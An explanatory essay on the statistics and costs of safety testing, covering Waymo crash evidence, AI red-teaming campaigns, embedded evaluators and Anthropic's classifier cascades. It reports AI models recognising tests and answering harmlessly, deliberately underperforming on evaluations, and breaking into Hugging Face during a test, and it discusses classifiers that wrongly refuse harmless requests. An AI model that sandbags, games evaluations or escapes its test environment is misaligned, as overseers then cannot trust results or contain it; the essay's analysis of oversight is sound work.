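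Suppose a second team would succeed against the unsafe model just as often, but against the safe one 85 per cent of the time. Five failures in a row by this team would multiply the odds that the model is safe by less than eight, which is weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate why a high success rate alone does not make a test informative. If developers report only how often attacks succeed, readers cannot tell the two teams apart.

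Running 4,400 automated prompts may well cost less than hiring the first team. The team has an advantage when harm is rarer. At a rate of one in a million, the automated list would need about 4.4 million prompts, whereas skilled attackers look for the weak point directly and adjust each attempt based on the last answer. Because each attempt depends on earlier ones, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

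A developer can estimate how good its attackers are by having them attack a model it knows is unsafe. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often the attackers succeed.

### When the assumptions fail

All these formulas assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often make many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, 100,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 29,000 independent ones. At the same ρ, 1,000 templates can never provide more information than 10,000 independent prompts, however many versions of each template there are.

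The test inputs must also resemble real ones. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmarks' designers intended some of this difference, since most users are not trying to cause harm. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

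The scoring rule also has to stay fixed, because it determines what counts as a failure. A stricter grader who counts partial help as harmful will record more failures. This can make testing for a rare harm affordable, much as counting injuries does for cars, but the test then measures how often partial help occurs.

The worst case is a model that recognises the test, which Bengio and colleagues found is happening more often. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a test and, if it does, gives only harmless answers throughout. It will pass at least half the time, so a clean result can at most double the odds that the model is the safer one. Spending more to go from 500 prompts to 5 million would not raise that limit, but making the test harder to recognise would. This is common-cause failure again, because every answer depends on whether the model recognises the test.

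### Evidence that passengers pay for

Developers must pay for trials themselves until release, when customers begin to share the cost. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts its rate at 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The difference amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which is far too many to explain by chance.

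The distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths. The 275 million figure assumed a comparison with the national average and no deaths along the way. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or death.

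Waymo has an interest in these results. Its cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but that would not explain the 82 per cent fall in crashes in which an airbag inflated. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. The institute had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and no other driverless-car company publishes its own.

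A company gathers this evidence faster as it grows. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. It now gives more than half a million a week, so it would cover the same distance in about two years if rides are as long as before. But for the flight software, even ten thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to collect enough failure-free hours.

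Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and a good record there is weak evidence of safety on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

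### Who bears the risk in the meantime

Evidence from the road comes only after the public has borne the risk. Pedestrians and other drivers did not agree to take part in the test, and they receive no share of the fares.

For deaths, though, putting driverless cars on the road may be the only way to measure the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately until large numbers of the cars are in use. Early release might also save lives overall if the cars improve faster on the road, although a bad crash could turn the public against the industry. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations and other tests first, followed by pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

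A small pilot program limits the harm if the cars turn out to be dangerous. If they killed people at ten times the rate of human drivers, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cause between two and three deaths a year, while 100,000 cars would cause about 2,400. The small fleet would reveal a death rate that high fairly soon, but not one only slightly above the human rate.

This argument for learning from use is reasonable for self-driving cars because each crash harms few people, somebody usually notices it, and the human drivers these cars replace also kill people. The argument is much weaker for failures that could kill thousands at once or that nobody notices. For example, an AI developer may never find out that one of its model's answers helped somebody build a weapon.

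### Old miles and new software

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its record. Many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. Waymo pools the miles from all versions because smaller samples would give less certain results, and it points out that recent miles make up most of the total.

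This problem is worse for rarer kinds of harm. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, a release that stays in use for 11 weeks will cover 44 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 166 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, would have about 29. A release as bad as human drivers would therefore stand out long before the 11 weeks ended. But human drivers would cause only about half a death on average in 44 million miles, so even a release with no deaths would provide hardly any evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

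Waymo responds that it evaluates every release before launch and uses the crash record to check whether that process works. Miles driven with older software are then still relevant to new software, as long as the company keeps approving releases in the same way and the process catches new kinds of fault.

Waymo's testing did not catch one rare failure in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some cars stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, and NHTSA had opened its investigation after media reports. The NTSB is also investigating, including an incident in Austin on 12 January, after the recall. Driving past a school bus does not count as a crash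 unless the car hits something, so crash statistics may not record a fault like this until a child is hurt.

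## Red-teaming AI models before each release

Like Waymo, AI developers can't assume that evidence about an old version applies to a new one, so most large developers run a testing campaign before they release a model. They have to pay for this testing again with each release. Outside testers have had much less time to do it since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### What happens in a campaign

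A campaign usually combines capability tests, which measure what a model could do for someone with harmful aims, with red-teaming of its safeguards. If a model can't help a beginner grow a virus even with its safeguards switched off, it matters little whether someone can get past its refusals. If the model can help, safety depends on the safeguards, so red-teamers try to bypass them.

The developer's own staff do much of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what outsiders add. For GPT-5, outside organisations tested whether the model could work unsupervised for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. They used tests from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. OpenAI also asked a panel of scientists to work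 through their own biological scenarios with a version trained to answer any request. The scientists then judged how much its answers would help a novice.

Outside testers usually get an early version of the model. Some also get versions with fewer safeguards, or can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. That reasoning sometimes shows that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

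When testers find a fault, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who may use it, or accept the risk. It then summarises the results in a system card, a document published with the model. The testers may publish too, but they sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they write. In September 2026 OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies such time, but a right of approval is harder to justify because it lets the company under test decide what its customers learn.

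Red-teaming results may not hold for the version of a model that customers receive. Testers often work on checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and every repair also changes the model.

### What a campaign costs

Developers rarely publish what they spend on a campaign, so most of the figures here are estimates.

The nearest guide to the cost of expert time is a rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues that an audit at their lowest level, which takes a few weeks, costs $300,000 to $600,000. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, regardless of what they find, but some decline.

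Computing costs depend on the kind of test. Running a fixed list of 100,000 prompts at a cent each would cost $1,000. Tests of hacking skill cost much more because the model may work on one task for hours. If testers ran 100 tasks ten times each, and each run took 5 million tokens, the output would cost $100,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's price. These figures are assumptions, but the difference helps explain a complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that good security tests are becoming too expensive to build.

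The test material can cost even more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. Each would also lose much of its value as a test once public, because later models could have read about it. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet, which would save the company money by putting the risk on whoever ran the software.

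Secure test environments have no comparable public price, but they are necessary because a model can attack outside systems during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. A developer needs an isolated environment for its own tests, so much of the cost is fixed. Outsiders who test a dangerous model on their own computers have to build a second one. Even a large budget may not be enough. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a box that will hold something much smarter than its builders.

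Delay may well cost more than everything else combined. If a new model would bring in $100 million a month more than the one it replaces, each week that testing delays its release costs about $23 million, and a six-month delay costs $600 million. Testing budgets don't include this cost, and hiring cheaper testers would not reduce it. A developer that fears a rival's release has even more reason to avoid delay.

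### From six months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, but testers of o3, which was due for release that month, had only days.

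Part of that drop may be harmless. OpenAI had far more experience by 2025, and it replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But the newspaper's sources also described less thorough tests and too few resources, which one would not expect if automation had only made the same work faster.

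OpenAI had also promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised data, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. This takes custom data, computing and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a model from early 2025, mentioned a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o but gave no such results for anything newer. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents what it does. This is stronger evidence of dilution than the number of days, because OpenAI had said it would run this particular test.

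A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the final model. The company said the two were nearly identical.

By July 2026 the complaint applied to more than one company. Some testers told Axios that they had days to study a model, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage limit stopped them from running large tests before the deadline.

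The cost of paying testers does not explain this very well. OpenAI got some of its outside testing free, from assessors who declined payment, and raising a usage cap for a few weeks would cost a large developer little compared with delaying a release. Computing capacity may be scarce just before a launch, and giving more people access to an unreleased model brings security risks. Chan thinks the short deadlines, limited access and costly tests all result from developers letting outsiders in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator who demands another month may not be invited back.

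### A trial with 153 novices

Testing whether AI helps a beginner do dangerous biology in a real laboratory, where manual skill and practice matter as well as knowledge, takes months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use AI models, which were the best from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to work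 out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors who did not know which group a participant was in judged the results.

Only nine people completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference could fairly easily have arisen by chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before getting stuck. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

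The trial had too few successes to show whether AI raised or lowered the completion rate. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would have needed roughly 500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

The 153 participants had up to 23,868 hours of laboratory time. Paying them an assumed $20 an hour for all of it would cost about $480,000, excluding the laboratory, its staff and its materials. A company that earns billions could afford this for each major model, but would have more trouble finding the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. An eight-week trial that began on 30 June would have ended a month after the Opus 5 card came out, and Hong and colleagues needed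 another six months to publish.

Their finding that mid-2025 models gave little help is also weak evidence about the much better models of late 2026. A finding of substantial help would have stayed relevant for longer, since later models are unlikely to be worse at biology.

Tests on a computer are much quicker than laboratory tests, but they can give a different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two studies do not contradict each other, because answering questions about cells is different from keeping cells alive. But a developer that used only computer tests would probably overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

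Occasional laboratory trials could still make the cheap computer tests more useful. If several trials showed which scores on these tests correlate with success in the laboratory, developers could run the tests on every release and repeat the trial only when scores rose sharply. Spending on trials would then depend less on the number of releases.

### What automated attackers can take over

Automation has helped most with work that requires many repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared published security tests of several 2025 models and found that Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 came from automated campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI's for o1 and o3 came from single attempts. In coding tasks, a single attempt got past Opus 4.5's defences 4.7 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 38 per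 cent of the time. A single-attempt test can therefore make a model look much safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

The next table shows the estimated cost of 200 attempts at each of 1,000 harmful goals, assuming that an automated attempt uses 2,000 tokens at $20 per million and that a human expert spends ten minutes per attempt at $200 an hour.

| Work | Automated | Human experts |
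|---|---|---|
| One goal, 200 attempts | $8 | $6,700 |
| 1,000 goals | $8,000 | $6.7 million |
| 1,000 goals, repeated for 12 releases | $96,000 | $80 million |

People would also need about 17 working years to get through the 1,000 goals once, so no developer ever had this work done by hand. Automation has mostly added tests that nobody would have run before. The automated figure excludes the salaries of the engineers who build the attacker and check its results. Human experts who chose their attempts well would also need fewer than 200.

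An automated attacker needs a list of goals, and somebody has to think of the dangers to put on it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, rather than from a user asking a finished model for something harmful, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for a living and hopes to do more of its work inside AI companies, but the timing of the incident supports the conclusion.

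Experts also have to interpret the results. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Even so, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. More test runs would not necessarily have resolved that uncertainty.

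Developers have started to use models for judgement as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review costs almost nothing and may catch mistakes, but Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies especially strongly here because Claude was reviewing an argument about the safety of Claude models.

### What the system cards and METR's reviews show

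Developers were still red-teaming their models in late 2026. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covers outside red-teaming campaigns and tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Developers save work by comparing new models with existing ones. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not extend what AI could do because it was less capable than the company's strongest models. It made a similar argument for Opus 5, which was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already rated very low. Anthropic still tested Opus 5 and found no new worrying behaviour.

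This form of graded assurance is sensible if danger depends mainly on capability. It works less well for a model's tendency to misbehave, which can grow without any gain in capability. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Sonnet 5 as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

Some of the testing has also moved from single releases to the whole company. Anthropic's August report has more than 60 pages on the danger that its models might pursue aims nobody gave them, in situations where this could do great harm. Its argument covers several models, including an unreleased one, and relies partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low.

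METR checked that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability is a good reason to call today's models safe, but it will stop applying as models improve.

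The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to cut any part of their text or block it, but did neither. METR had far better access for its November assessment, but discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take more on trust in the November assessment than in the review, although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

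### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside testers mostly used to send requests to a model from their own offices, shortly before its release. They could not learn this way whether a developer monitored its own AI agents or how it responded when one misbehaved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of these questions that covered one month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee.

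In October a METR team began receiving such access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, on narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this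 kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four credible and gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily, but agrees that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

These restrictions save OpenAI very little money, since an extra account on a messaging system costs almost nothing. They let the company avoid the risk that outsiders will see trade secrets or something embarrassing, and making evaluation cheaper would not reduce that risk.

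Embedding a team of assessors changes how the cost grows with the number of releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every three months. If a resident team costs $3 million a year, the cost per release is $250,000 when the developer releases 12 models a year and $125,000 when it releases 24. The team can also start while a model is in training, so its work may delay the release less. But if the number of releases doubles and the team does not grow, each model gets half as much attention.

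In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests barring developers from using a new version of a powerful model internally, except for safety tests, until a fixed period has passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A developer would then gain nothing by cutting its tests short, because it could not use the model any sooner. Ten days would still be too short for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, and even 90 would leave only about a month to analyse the results.

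### Models that nobody retests

All these campaigns test the developer's own version of a model. If the developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour, train it further and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take it back. Auditing 1,000 modified versions at even $300,000 each would cost $300 million, and no single person or company would have a reason to pay for it.

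Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it tried to use one test to cover all the modified versions other people might make. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured how dangerous it was. If their worst version was not dangerous enough to matter, other people's versions probably would not be either. This approach lets a developer pay for testing once instead of for every modification.

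OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. It explains that the work took a great deal of computing and skills that few organisations outside the major developers have. These demands were clearly a reason for choosing a review, which was a weaker check because the reviewers had to rely on experiments that OpenAI had run. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the fine-tuning process.

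The result also becomes less reliable over time, because it applies only to people with no better data, skills or computing power than OpenAI's researchers had in 2025. Someone with better training data in 2027 could make the same downloaded model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

Most people who modify a model mean no harm, but they can weaken its safeguards by accident, as a bank might when training one to answer customers' questions. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through companies like banks and news organisations, which deploy models that others built. If the original developer shared its automated tests, such a company could afford to spend $8,000 repeating them after each change. The tests would show whether the old safeguards still worked, but not whether the changes had created a new danger. People who download a model to remove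 its safeguards will not run the tests.

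## Checks that run on every AI request

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can check each request as it arrives, which nobody can do for a model that other people have downloaded. The checks apply to users' actual requests and the model's actual answers, so testers do not have to predict either.

But it is a per-use cost, the hardest of the four types to sustain at scale. The total cost grows with traffic, but so does revenue. A bigger problem arises when answers become cheaper to produce and checks do not. Suppose a service spends 1 cent producing an answer and 0.1 cents checking it, so the check adds 10 per cent to the cost. If better chips and smaller models cut the cost of the answer to 0.2 cents and the check still costs 0.1 cents, the check adds 50 per cent. A competitor that skips the check can then supply the same answer for a third less. Checks done by AI models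 also get cheaper, but checks done by people do not.

Checks can also add delay. If a check has to finish before the user sees anything, everyone waits, including the great majority who asked for something harmless. Half a second hardly matters in a chat, but an AI agent might call a model 200 times to finish one task, which would add 100 seconds.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for each answer from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Solvers can prove that a tiny change to a photograph will not alter a network's answer, but they work only on fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, works with a network of any size because it only requires running the network many times.

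The computer makes many copies of the photograph and adds different random noise to each one. It runs the classifier on every copy and gives the most common answer. From the number of copies that agreed, it calculates p, a cautious estimate of the chance that a noisy copy gets that answer. If p is more than one half, the answer is guaranteed against any change to the photograph smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

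Here σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and 97.7 per cent of noisy copies get the same answer, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5. The guarantee works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one and the majority answer cannot change.

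Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 copies per photograph because, as with the rule of three, even a unanimous result from a few copies does not show that p is close to 1. The next table gives the largest radius that different numbers of copies can certify with 99.9 per cent confidence, if every copy gets the same answer and σ is 0.25. The times assume that one run of the classifier takes a millisecond.

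| Noisy copies | Time | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 10 seconds | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 1.09 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 multiplies the computing by 100 and the radius by about 1.5. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing. At 100,000 copies per picture, a car camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require 3 million runs of the classifier every second.

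The guarantee also covers only small changes to an image. The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. A radius of 0.5 allows one pixel to change by about half the brightness range, or 1,000 pixels to change by 4 levels out of 255 each. The photographs in the experiment had about 50,000 pixels each, so a sticker on a road sign would easily exceed the limit.

Even at that radius, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for only 49 per cent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. At a radius of 3, they could do so for 12 per cent. The noise also made the classifier less accurate on unaltered photographs. The version for a radius of 0.5 got 67 per cent of them right, whereas an ordinary network of the same type gets about 76 per cent.

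The 100,000-fold increase in computing would have been enough to keep the method in research. But even with unlimited computing, the method would have produced a less accurate classifier, with a guarantee for half of its answers against changes that few real failures resemble. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to certify regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results about the method. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, because they do not choose from a fixed list of answers and attackers can reword a request rather than make small changes to pixels.

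A developer could avoid the extra computation on each use by certifying a few hundred test photographs before each release, but the certificates would not cover the photographs that users send.

### Human review and sampling

People can judge almost any kind of output, including the open-ended answers that randomised smoothing cannot handle. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) puts the price of a commercial labelling service at $0.08 per item, roughly 100 times the cost of asking an AI model at the time. Checking a billion requests a day at that price would cost $80 million a day, or about $29 billion a year. If each item took 30 seconds, it would also require more than a million people reading for eight hours a day without a break. The price is for simple labelling, and somebody who can recognise a dangerous step in a chemistry answer costs far more.

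People can review every AI output when there are few of them and each is worth a lot. A law firm can have a lawyer read every contract an AI model drafts, because the client pays hundreds or thousands of dollars for each one. A company that runs a popular chatbot can have people read only a sample of its responses.

If reviewers read 100,000 answers chosen at random from the day's billion, the cost falls to $8,000 a day. Even if they find nothing wrong, by the rule of three the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 a day across the whole service. Unlike full review, sampling supports a claim only about the average, not about each answer. Developers can use sampling to measure how often a model misbehaves and find what to fix, but it stops almost none of the harm on the day because users have already received the answers by the time anyone reviews them.

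Reviewers can do more good if a model selects what they see. *Supporting Human Raters* recommends this arrangement, with models making the routine decisions and people taking the cases that need their judgement. If a review always gives the right answer, it is worth paying for when

probability that the model is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies when a model should pass an item to a person, for reviews that cost between 40 and 90 per cent as much as a mistake. In its main setting, the figure is 64 per cent. If a review costs 8 cents, a mistake would then cost only 12.5 cents, and a person should see the item only if the model is more likely than not to be wrong. These figures may suit everyday moderation, where a mistake means that a rude comment stays up. But if a mistake costs $1,000, the same review is worthwhile even when the chance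 of a mistake is 1 in 12,500. For the most dangerous subjects, the rule would send a great many harmless conversations to people, and there might not be enough qualified people to read them.

The case for replacing people with models is already strong for routine work. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compares models with human reviewers at deciding which videos are suitable to place ads beside. All the models cost much less than the human reviewers, and the small models were as accurate as larger, more expensive ones.

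### Anthropic's first classifiers

Since 2025 Anthropic has published details of safety classifiers, which are AI models trained to read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so paying to run them does not protect against fraud, for example.

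The first prototype was hard to get past, but it blocked too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An updated version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it increased computing by 23.7 per cent and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would have to spend another $237 million. A service with a billion harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse another 3.8 million of them, and wrongful refusals can drive users to a competitor.

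Better training prevented some wrongful refusals. Anthropic's researchers generated the training examples from written lists of forbidden and permitted topics. The full research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that including examples from the permitted list made the classifiers over 40 per cent more robust against attack. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced wrongful refusals by adding the harmless topics that an earlier version had tended to block and then retraining. Developers pay for retraining once per version of the classifier, and it can save users from millions of mistaken refusals.

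### A cheap check before an expensive one

The extra computing was harder to remove by training. Anthropic dealt with it by using a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and an expensive check sees only what the cheap one flags. Its cost per request is

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of traffic that the cheap check passes on. Suppose the cheap check costs 0.5 per cent as much as answering the request, the expensive one costs 25 per cent, and the cheap check flags 2 per cent of traffic. The total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 25 = 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for running the expensive check on everything.

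The cascade saves money but misses more harmful requests, because the expensive check runs only on requests that the cheap check flags. If the expensive check catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests it examines, running it on everything would miss 1 per cent. If the cheap check flags only 95 per cent of harmful requests, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.99, or 94 per cent, and misses 6 per cent. Improving the expensive check cannot bring the total above 95 per cent. The developer can instead set the cheap check to flag more requests. Flagging 10 per cent of traffic would raise the cost of checking to 3 per cent of the cost of a request, and would probably catch more of the harmful ones. Most flagged requests would be harmless, but this matters much less than it would for a single check, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

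*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two cascades built at Anthropic with two other systems. One is like the 2025 system, which had separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The other is a single larger classifier that reads the request and answer together.

| System | Computing used by the checks | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
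| One larger classifier for both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade that starts with a small model | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the cascade with a small model, the first check used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77 per cent of that. Reducing the second check's compute would have saved little at this point, so the researchers looked for a first check that used less.

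One check, called a linear probe, uses calculations that the main model already does. As a model writes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it is processing. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds them up to give a danger score. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe scores the answer as the model writes it, so the user does not have to wait for a separate check afterwards. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not raise the alarm.

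In a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second check. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the other cascade's 0.43, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. It also fits Anthropic's figure of about 1 per cent extra computing for the new system, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 is 0.8.

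Only part of this saving comes from the cascade. Switching from the single large classifier to the first cascade cut costs by a factor of 5.4, but a newer, more efficient model for the expensive check would have cut them by a factor of 3 without a cascade.

In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073 per cent of requests with the older design to 0.05 per cent with the new one. They also compare the 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic had reported for the older design a year earlier, which makes the fall look like almost nine-tenths. The two figures for the older design probably differ because the researchers rebuilt it and reset its thresholds. The 0.05 per cent includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower.

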